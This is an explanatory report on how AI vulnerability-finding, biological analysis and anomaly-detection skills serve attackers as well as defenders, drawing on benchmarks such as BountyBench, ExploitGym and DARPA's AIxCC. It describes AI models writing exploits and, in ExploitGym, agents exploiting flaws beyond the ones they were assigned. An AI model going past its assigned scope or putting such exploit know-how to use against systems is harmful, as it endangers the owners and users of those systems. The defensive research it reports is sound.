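# Dual-use symmetry of defensive AI: vulnerability discovery, biological analysis and anomaly detection

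## What are defensive AI capabilities, and in what sense are they dual-use?

Defensive AI capabilities are skills of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help people protect something, such as software, a computer network or the health of a population. Examples include finding flaws in program code and identifying a virus from its genetic sequence. Many of these skills are dual-use, meaning they can also serve harmful ends. An attacker who wants to break into a program, for example, also needs to find its flaws. Researchers and technologists still often single out defensive skills for extra support, because they look like the safe part of a technology that also has dangerous uses. Dual-use symmetry is the degree to which a capability helps attackers as much as defenders.

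### Three families of tasks

Code auditing means searching software for mistakes that could harm its owner or users. For example, a program may receive messages over the internet that each begin with a number giving the message's length. The program sets aside room for 256 characters, then copies in as many as the number specifies. A message with a stated length of 5,000 overruns the space and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it in memory, and a sender who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the machine. An AI auditor reads the code, finds that no line compares the stated length with the available room, and proposes adding one. Real cases are harder, often because the copying and the missing check belong in different files thousands of lines apart. Progress on such tasks has been fast, and *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the think tank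 Center for a New American Security, gives one reason: a computer can often grade attempts to identify or exploit flaws automatically, which yields a large supply of training signals.

Biological analysis covers questions about living things and their genes. Suppose a hospital has a patient with an unexplained pneumonia. The laboratory reads the genetic material in a sample, and software finds the closest match among catalogued genomes, perhaps a familiar virus with a few changes. Doctors then want to know what the changes do, such as whether a mutation in the protein that attaches the virus to human cells makes it attach more tightly or escape the antibodies of vaccinated people. Models trained on large collections of protein sequences can estimate such effects before anyone grows the virus. Vaccine designers need this information, and so would someone trying to make a pathogen worse. The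 second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not establish that the models would provide such help, and it concerns scientific help in general, of which predicting a mutation's effect is a small part.

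Anomaly detection models what is normal and flags departures from it. Suppose a computer in an accounting department usually exchanges a few megabytes a day with the company's own servers, then one night sends 40 gigabytes to an address abroad. The detector raises an alert, and a person finds out whether this was theft or a badly scheduled backup. Older tools matched files against the signatures of known malicious programs, but by 2018, according to Withers, up to 94 percent of the malicious programs that defenders discovered could change their own code while keeping their harmful function, so defenders came to rely on models of behavior. The same approach applies to biological sequences, for instance when DNA manufacturers screen synthesis orders for dangerous material.

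Anomaly analysis is available to attackers as well as defenders, though it looks the most purely defensive of the three families because detecting an intrusion does not give anyone access to a system. Withers reports that leading Chinese universities with ties to state-sponsored hacking groups are researching anomaly detection and malware classification. This is weak evidence of offensive use, because those universities and their government also have networks to protect.

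### The life of a software flaw

Security researchers call the missing length check in the message program a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not want. A researcher who suspects the flaw may send a message announcing 5,000 characters and watch the program crash. That message is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real. An exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability, here perhaps by placing the attacker's own instructions in the overwritten memory. Turning a crash into a reliable exploit can take much more work, and sometimes nobody manages it.

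The program's maintainers remove the vulnerability with a patch, a change to the software. In this case, the patch may be a single line that rejects messages longer than 256 characters. Until a patch exists, the vulnerability is called a zero-day, because the maintainers have had zero days to fix it. Once it is public or patched, it becomes an N-day on every system that has not yet updated, where N is the number of days that have passed. A patch protects only the machines that install it, so a hospital that updates its equipment once a year can remain vulnerable for months after the maintainers have fixed the flaw.

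Researchers who find a vulnerability usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishing it after an agreed time. By publication, the flaw normally has an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each disclosed vulnerability a shared identifier. Defenders use the catalog to decide what to patch, but attackers can read it too.

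### Why defensive capabilities find favor

The general argument for supporting these skills is differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably fail to stop everyone from developing it, but that people can influence how fast, and perhaps in what order, technologies arrive. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological warfare agents. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators, who might delay technologies that raise a risk and prefer defensive,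 safety or substitute technologies that lower it. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), changed the name but kept the approach. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, called a related view d/acc, for defensive (or decentralized, or differential) acceleration. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes the movement that grew from that essay, whose pillars include biological, physical, cyber and information defense. Code auditors, pathogen diagnostics and network monitors fit easily into these programs.

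This requires someone to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, preferably in advance. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives an example of that judgment failing. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work out of the open literature, and American engineers later translated it and used it in building the stealth bomber. Sandberg still considers some cases fairly obvious, such as solar power being roughly good and a long-lived new poison roughly bad. But Sandberg expects the strategy to work best for technologies with direct effects, and less well for general-purpose ones, whose consequences are hard to foresee and usually mixed.

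An AI code auditor can help attackers as well as defenders, unlike a car seat belt, which Sandberg lists as a defensive technology and which is of almost no use to a driver who wants to cause a crash. Code auditors are also rarely a separate product of research. Withers notes that the best coding models have been either the most capable general-purpose language models or descendants of them. A developer who improves such a model's code auditing may also improve its general coding ability, making it more useful for breaking into systems.

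### Jervis's two questions

Diplomats had the same difficulty with weapons at the disarmament conferences between the world wars, where they spent much of their time trying to separate offensive arms from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was impossible because whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at." The British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if the boundary was blurred.

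The political scientist Robert Jervis took up this dispute in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is the tendency of measures that make one state safer to make other states less safe, even when nobody intends an attack. Jervis found that the strength of this effect depends largely on whether offensive means can be told apart from defensive ones and whether offense or defense has the advantage.

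Jervis partly agreed with Simon about whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. Few weapons are useful only for attack, but some are almost purely defensive, and the best sign of these is that they cannot move. A fortress can hold off an army but cannot occupy a neighbor's land. Warning systems are also almost purely defensive, as was Russia's choice of a different railroad gauge, which kept foreign trains off its tracks. Even a defensive weapon can support an attack in some contexts. Anti-aircraft missiles are useful only once enemy planes arrive, but Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without them, because they covered the advancing troops.

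The mobility test carries over to software fairly well. An installed patch is like a fortification, because it stays on the defender's machine and can't be used to attack anything, though a careful reader may learn from its text where the vulnerability was. The ability to find vulnerabilities is highly mobile, since it works equally well on one's own code and on any other code one can obtain.

Jervis proposed judging whether offense or defense has the advantage by whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. He also proposed a separate test of whether, with given forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. Cybersecurity researchers use much the same measure as the first test. They define the offense-defense balance as how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend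 to stop the attack. Withers adds that the balance depends on the particular attacker and defender, their aims and the available technology.

The two questions are independent, so they give four possible worlds. Jervis called the world "doubly dangerous" if offense has the advantage and nobody can tell the two postures apart, and "doubly stable" if defense has the advantage and the postures can be told apart. If offense has the advantage but the postures differ, peaceful states can at least recognize aggressors and get some warning. If defense has the advantage but the postures look alike, states still alarm each other to some extent, but each increase in arms adds more to its owner's security than it takes from the neighbors', and peaceful states can usually live side by side. Jervis thought that this last world came closest to most periods of history.

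If that is right, weapons have usually served both offense and defense, and defenders have often done well under those conditions. Knowing that a capability is dual-use means we can't label it purely offensive or defensive, but we still don't know whether it gives attackers or defenders the advantage.

### Skill and benefit

For AI capabilities, the two questions are whether both sides can use a capability (symmetry of skill) and whether both gain equally from using it (symmetry of benefit). Symmetry of skill does not imply symmetry of benefit.

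Suppose a break-in costs the attacker $100,000 and preventing it costs the defender $200,000, so the attacker spends 50 cents for each dollar the defender spends. Both sides then obtain the same AI model, which halves the cost of searching code for vulnerabilities and changes nothing else. The effect on this ratio depends on what share of each side's costs was originally spent on searching.

| Spending on search before the model | Attacker's new bill | Defender's new bill | Attacker's cost per dollar of defense |
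|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker $50,000, defender $100,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | $0.50 |
| Attacker $80,000, defender $20,000 | $60,000 | $190,000 | $0.32 |
| Attacker $20,000, defender $160,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $0.75 |

In general, if a capability multiplies the attacker's costs by *a* and the defender's by *d*, it multiplies the attacker's cost per dollar of defense by *a*/*d*. Skill is symmetric when the capability can push both *a* and *d* below 1, but benefit is symmetric only when *a* equals *d*. Every row of the table has the same model, with the same skill, used by the same attacker and defender, yet the balance stays put in one row, moves toward the attacker in another and moves toward the defender in another. Even in the row that favors the defender, attacking remains cheaper than defending, so a capability can help defenders more and still leave them at a disadvantage.

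Bostrom wrote that developments that advance offense and defense equally are "neutral from a security perspective," except that they may extend the lead of countries one considers responsible over their potential enemies. A technology that both attackers and defenders use may not help them equally, so it could improve security, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Bostrom also noted that even neutral developments can have other benefits, such as protection against natural hazards. A tool that identifies pathogens, for example, would be useful even if there were no bioterrorists.

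Several things can make *a* and *d* differ. One side may get a model earlier, which was the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, or may have more left to do once the model has finished. On the second point, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI can compress an attacker's reconnaissance and search into fewer steps, whereas a defender must still validate alerts, coordinate between teams and install patches without breaking anything. This is the middle row of the table, and the National Academies therefore expect near-term advances to favor attackers, though they think sustained investment could later shift the balance toward defenders. Withers judges that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but warns that this may not last. If the strongest models stay expensive to run, a defender may be unable to afford them for every system that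 needs protection, while an attacker can still pay to aim one at a single promising target.

Both forecasts are consistent with both sides being able to use the technology. The forecasts concern *a* and *d*, which are much harder to observe than skill. A benchmark can show that a model finds vulnerabilities, but determining who gains more requires knowing what attackers and defenders each spend, what else limits them, and what they do with the flaws they find. Attackers do not publish this information. The National Academies find no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

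## Why does the same skill serve attackers and defenders?

Finding a vulnerability takes the same work whether the finder plans to fix it or use it. For example, the message program described earlier has room for 256 characters but never checks a message's stated length against that limit. A maintainer and an intruder who both have the code would look for this mistake in much the same way, and their tasks would differ only after they had confirmed it.

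### The shared steps

Attackers and defenders both begin by choosing where to look. Code that takes in data from strangers deserves more attention than code that sets the color of a button, so they start with the routine that receives messages. They follow a message's stated length through the program, checking whether anything limits it. If nothing does by the time the program copies the message, they suspect a flaw. They could still be wrong, because code in another file may reject long messages earlier. To check, they run the program on their own computer and send it a message that is too long, which serves as a proof of concept if the program crashes at the suspected line.

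AI systems follow the same routine. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it initially gave only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies then worked through the files from the highest rating down. Each copy read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to test its guesses. It then reported either that it had found nothing or a bug with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. A final copy judged whether the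 bug was real and important.

This procedure is the same whatever the user intends. A maintainer can use the resulting bug report to fix the code, and an attacker can use it to start building an exploit. Both also benefit from the confirmation step, since neither wants to waste time on a flaw that doesn't exist. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues credit software that detects memory errors, which separates real bugs from false ones.

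One of Mythos Preview's finds, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, was also a missing check. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, tracks which ranges of data another computer has received. Its code checked that the end of each range was plausible but never checked the start. This was normally harmless, but combined with a second mistake it let a stranger crash the machine remotely. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and these also produced several dozen other findings.

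### Where the work divides

As the defender, the program's maintainer writes the missing length check. Before releasing it, the maintainer has to confirm that the proof of concept no longer works, that ordinary messages still get through, and that the program doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere, such as when it copies the sender's name. This takes some knowledge of what the program is for. If some customers legitimately send 300 characters, the right repair is a larger buffer, because rejecting their messages would break the product. Once the patch is released, everyone who runs the program has to install it.

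The attacker does not need to keep the program working for its customers. But so far the attacker has only a crash, which by itself just interrupts the service. Taking over the machine means controlling what the extra characters overwrite, and several common defenses make this hard. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, a test of exploit writing, include three of them:

- A stack canary is a secret value that sits where an overrun would change it, so the program can notice the damage and stop.
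- Address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to aim.
- A sandbox confines a successful overrun to one region of memory.

An exploit should also get past these defenses every time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt, so stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. The attacker must then find a machine that runs the unpatched program and accepts messages from outside. Once inside, the attacker has to avoid anomaly detectors, for instance by not sending 40 gigabytes abroad in one night.

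AI systems have also made progress on these later steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. In these controlled tests, the evaluators directed the model to attack and gave it network access, which a real outsider would first have to obtain.

Because an attacker has to take extra steps, a flaw can be worth fixing but of little use to them. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a malicious file write a few bytes outside the memory meant for it. Carlini and colleagues thought this would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

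Writing exploits is mostly attackers' work, but defenders do it too. Wang and colleagues note that it helps defenders judge how severe a vulnerability is, decide what to patch first and test whether other protections hold. A maintainer with 200 open bug reports and time to fix ten needs to know which bugs would give an attacker control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reports that the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could chain minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them choose which minor bugs to fix. Trying to exploit a suspected flaw is also a good test of whether it is real, and Epoch AI attributes the model's low rate of false alarms partly to this.

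### Cyber skill from general training

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic's researchers did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." They say the same improvements made the model substantially better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

This is plausible because writing an exploit is much like fixing an ordinary bug. Both involve tracking a program's state, predicting what a small change will do, running it, reading the error and trying again. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, also compare finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to software development. They infer that developers cannot remove the ability by filtering malicious code out of the training data, because a model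 can reason its way to an attack it has never read about.

AI models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them for a while, but this gap, which favored defenders, lasted less than one generation of models. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Its researchers had given the model flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

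Outsiders can't check the claim about training, and it doesn't rule out security material in the general coding data. General progress also doesn't always raise exploit scores. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Wang and colleagues found in the transcripts that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging that a flaw was not exploitable, so its score reflects its persistence as well as its ability.

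### Should defenders train agents to hack?

If offensive skill comes with general ability anyway, defenders might do well to cultivate it, and Zhuo and colleagues argue that they must. They note that a shortage of skilled attackers has long forced criminals to choose between tailored attacks on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on thousands. An AI agent could tailor its attacks to thousands of targets at little extra cost, so attackers could profit even if most attempts failed. For example, if each attempt costs $5 in computing and one in a hundred brings in $1,000, the attacker spends an average of $500 for every $1,000 brought in.

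Zhuo and colleagues doubt that developers can prevent this with data filtering, refusal training or output filters. Attackers can train their own model or use an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The researchers also think defenders need to do more than search for flaws, because a list of flaws doesn't show which ones attackers will use or how. They want defenders to have AI agents that attack local copies of the defenders' systems, much as human penetration testers already break into systems with the owner's permission.

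Their plan has three parts:

- Researchers would build benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, including stages that existing tests skip, such as chaining exploits together.
- They would train agents by trial and error in simulated networks, where it is easy to tell whether an attack worked, instead of steering general models through scripted steps.
- Organizations would keep the strongest agents inside isolated, audited test networks and use what they find to train defensive-only agents, which detect, diagnose and repair flaws and which anyone could safely use.

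One objection to training an agent to hack is that it becomes a better hacking tool for whoever gets hold of it. Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping such an agent out of real attackers' hands would be even harder than training it. They also argue that access controls break down as capabilities spread, because restricted models can leak and other people can replicate them, a problem that also applies to their own plan for containing the agent.

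*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes earlier work on whether it is ethical to teach students to break into computers. That work concluded that competent defenders need to learn attack techniques, and proposed codes of conduct, supervision and certification as safeguards. These safeguards suit people better than software, because a graduate is one person who spent years learning, whereas anyone with a copy of a capable agent can run it many times over with little training of their own.

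Happe and colleagues emphasize this fall in the skill needed to attack. They also say that requiring a human to approve each step prevents accidents but does not stop a malicious user, who can approve the attack. They judge that the short-term effect favors attackers on balance, though the same technology may eventually give more people access to good defensive practice. They base this judgment on ethical and economic reasoning and do not measure either side's gains.

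The disagreement depends largely on timing. If attackers will have equally good agents within months anyway, training them early in containment adds little risk and gives defenders those months to repair what the agents find. If attackers would otherwise have lacked these abilities for years, a single leaked copy could do more harm than the repairs prevent. Zhuo and colleagues call AI-driven attacks inevitable, which fits the shorter timeline.

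Their plan also assumes that an agent can be good at repair without being equally good at attack. Attackers can learn about a flaw from the published patch that repairs it, but an agent that diagnoses flaws in its owner's code can also find new ones in other people's code. Some experiments provide evidence on how separate these skills are by scoring AI agents on both attack and defense using the same systems.

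### BountyBench: one set of flaws, three tasks

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 vulnerabilities from 25 real software systems. Organizations had paid outside researchers rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws, which gives some idea of their importance. One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any user delete another user's project because the code never checked whether the project belonged to the organization of the user deleting it.

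Each flaw had three tasks. In the Detect task, the agent received the code and a running copy of the system but no information about the flaw. It had to submit an attack script, which usually counted if it worked against the current version and failed against a patched one. In the Exploit task, the agent also received the details of the flaw and had to achieve a specified result, such as deleting a particular project. In the Patch task, it received the details and had to fix the code. The patch passed if the system's health checks then succeeded and a known exploit failed. One successful patch for Lunary only added a condition that the project belong to the user's organization.

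Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents and gave each one up to three attempts per task. Three of the agents were commercial coding tools, and the other five were simple custom programs that let a model run commands in a terminal.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
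| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The commercial tools look much better at defense than attack, but this probably has more to do with the tools than the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched more than it exploited inside Claude Code and did the reverse inside the custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools' file-reading and editing functions help with patches but help little with exploits. Safety refusals may also have lowered the attack scores, since the two Codex agents refused 14.1 and 11.2 percent of the time.

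The 90 percent patching score is also easy to misread, because the patching agent already knows what the flaw is, while a defender usually doesn't. Codex CLI with o3-high succeeded on 5 of the 40 Detect tasks (12.5 percent), so if it had to find each flaw before fixing it, it could have repaired at most those 5. An attacker who starts with no information faces the same Detect task. The benchmark therefore gives little sign that defenders have an advantage when neither side knows the flaw.

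Telling agents only the general category of weakness, such as a failure to check a user's authorization, raised the total value of the flaws they detected from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so an attacker or a defender with enough money could try them all.

Patching nine flaws in ten can leave a system exposed even when the defender knows about every flaw. If a program has ten exploitable vulnerabilities and each patch independently has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of closing all ten is only about 35 percent, and an attacker may need just one that remains open. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the scoring can also count inadequate patches as successes. A patch that blocks the known exploit may leave another route open, or break a part of the program that the health checks don't cover.

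### A live contest

In *Cybersecurity AI*, published later in 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI attackers against AI defenders in an attack-and-defense capture-the-flag contest. Each team protected its own computer while trying to retrieve hidden text (the flag) from the other team's. The teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each ran one attacking agent and one defending agent. All four agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Each defender had a password that gave it full control of its own team's machine, while each attacker knew only its target's network address. A match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services went down.

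The 23 matches involved 46 teams. Whether attack or defense did better depended on how strictly the researchers defined a successful defense.

| What counted as success | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: patched and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: patched, kept services running and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

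With the loosest definition, defense did significantly better than attack (*p* = 0.019; a gap at least this large would arise about 2 percent of the time if the true rates were equal). With either stricter definition, the difference was not statistically significant. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login, and took services down in the process. More than half the teams that patched something failed to keep services fully available.

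Balassone and colleagues interpret the stricter comparisons as near-parity and as evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers. But 46 teams are too few to establish parity. For the strictest definition, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defense to a 29.7-point advantage for attack. That definition is also an odd measure of safety. Attackers got into only 13 machines, yet most of the other 33 did not count as successful defenses because the defender had patched nothing or had lost some availability.

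The defenders in this contest had to find the flaws themselves. Of the 46 teams, 28 detected a vulnerability, and 25 of those (89 percent) patched one. That rate is close to the best BountyBench patching scores, although the models, flaws and scoring were different. In both experiments, agents could usually fix a flaw they knew about, and many failures came at the earlier step of finding it.

The format probably limited the attackers. Six teams captured a first flag, but only one went on to gain full control of the opposing machine, perhaps partly because attacks that need several steps had to fit within 15 minutes. People also sometimes had to step in, for example when an attacking agent struggled to set up a remote connection. Alias Robotics, the company that makes the agent software, took part in the study. Further matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) put a model called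 alias1 against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines for 20 minutes each, and most ended in ties.

### From crash to control in 2026

These scores are from 2025 models, and the field has advanced quickly since. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can crash a program given a description of a known flaw, which is the proof-of-concept step that attackers and defenders share. Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 28.9 percent in February 2026, but by June Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated. Newer tests therefore focus on what an attacker has to do after the crash.

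*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. Each model received the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, which is also what an attacker has after reading a published fix. All of V8's usual defenses were on. The benchmark has 16 checkpoints grouped into five levels, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program grades each checkpoint using values that change on every run, so a model can't pass by printing the expected answer or reusing an address that worked once. For each level, the table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which each selected model passed at least one checkpoint, counting the best of three attempts.

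| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Gained a foothold inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Lee and Brumley's tests, the publicly available models could often produce a proof of concept but almost never a full exploit. GPT-5.5 did manage to run its own code through one vulnerability when they used OpenAI's coding tool instead of their standard setup. At least for a heavily protected target, then, a model can be good at triggering a flaw without being good at exploiting it. But Mythos Preview, with the same limit of 300 steps, produced full exploits for 18 vulnerabilities at an average cost of about $204 per attempt.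 In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models of its level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, so this gap between the two skills may not last.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary applications, V8 and the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system. Wang and colleagues gave each agent an input that triggers the flaw and two hours to turn it into an attack. To succeed, the agent had to retrieve a secret it could reach only through unauthorized code execution, and an AI judge had to agree that it had used the intended flaw. They ran the tests through programs that relax safeguards for approved security researchers. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while no other model managed more than 15. Mythos Preview's total is 17 percent of the tasks, but some of the flaws can't be exploited in this way. The benchmark's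 creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent can be, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the feasible tasks.

Wang and colleagues switched off standard defenses such as ASLR and the V8 sandbox for the main runs. When they repeated the successful tasks with these defenses on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Four of the seven models no longer succeeded at all. Defenses that don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw can therefore stop many exploits, including those for flaws nobody has found yet.

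Agents also frequently attacked flaws other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, 69 of them through other flaws, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, 90 of them through other flaws. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one, sometimes by fuzzing (feeding the program many generated inputs and watching for crashes). Such an agent discovers and exploits vulnerabilities in the same session, which makes it difficult to allow one skill without the other.

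Epoch AI nevertheless finds that AI models' skills at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities have advanced unevenly. It estimates from about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mainly in exploit development. It also estimates that the model's successor, Mythos 5, is modestly better. The evidence for a similar jump in discovery is weaker. Companies reported many more vulnerabilities after they received Mythos Preview, but they were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding them.

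Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which models write rules for detecting attacks, is the only one of those benchmarks explicitly about defense. ExploitBench and ExploitGym record large gains but don't score patches, so gains in repair could have been equally large or much smaller.

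## What did automated bug-finding competitions show?

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has run two large contests that scored repair as well as discovery. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, each team's system searched the contest's programs for flaws, attacked its rivals' copies and repaired its own without human help. The programs were written for the contest and ran on a special operating system, DECREE, so success was weak evidence that the systems would work on ordinary software.

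The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, moved to real open-source programs and dropped the attacking half. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis in *SoK*. They had access to the organizers' database and the code of all seven systems. Many of them belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, and others belonged to two other finalist teams or to the company that organized the contest.

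### How a cyber reasoning system works

The contestants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSS-CRS* that older security tools usually handle only one stage of this work. A cyber reasoning system combines the stages, using fuzzing, static analysis and language models.

A fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, alters them at random and runs the program on each result. It keeps any input that reaches new code and alters that one next. The contest's programs also contained sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. With these checks, an overrun that might otherwise pass unnoticed causes a crash.

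Random changes work badly on programs that are strict about their input. If the message program described earlier expected compressed messages, nearly every altered message would fail to decompress and never reach the faulty line. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short Python script that produces a correctly compressed message of 5,000 characters. Six of the seven teams used models to create inputs for their fuzzers, and all six had the models write scripts like this instead of the inputs themselves.

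Static analysis examines code without running it and lists suspicious places, such as a copy with no length check before it. Many of these are false alarms, so several teams had language models filter the list and then try to trigger the remaining candidates. Inputs that nearly triggered a bug went to the fuzzer, which might alter them into ones that did. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, also describes symbolic execution, which works out what input would take a program down a particular path. According to Chin and colleagues, the component that used it contributed only 1.7 percent of the Atlantis system's results.

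Once the system had a crashing input, it prompted a language model for the cause and a repair. It rebuilt the program with the repair, ran the crashing input again and usually ran the project's tests too. If anything failed, the model tried again with the error message. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) notes that the test script gave no further guidance about what the code was supposed to do.

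After the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs to see what the language models had added. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have stricter formats. Six of the contest systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that this fuzzing missed. The researchers credit most of the improvement to language models, partly because three of the teams had added little else to basic fuzzing.

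### Planted flaws and points

The organizers copied 24 real projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, and inserted flaws into most of them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on historical ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system had to search an entire codebase. In the other 32, it received a recent change to the code and had to check whether it introduced a flaw. Eight of those changes contained no planted flaw and tested only whether systems would find real ones.

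Systems could earn points in four ways:

- An input that triggered a flaw, which the rules called a proof of vulnerability, earned 1 to 2 points.
- A patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned 3 to 6 points.
- A correct judgment on whether a static-analysis warning was real earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- A report linking the findings about one flaw earned up to 7 points if the links were correct and lost up to 7 if they were not.

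Points for the first three fell by as much as half toward the deadline, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The organizers set these weights by how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. Proofs of vulnerability accounted for only about 29 percent of the points in the final, so a team that could find flaws but not fix them had little chance of winning. Team Atlanta built eight different patching agents. The rules gave no points for turning a crash into a working exploit, so no team had any reason to build an exploit writer.

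### The final results

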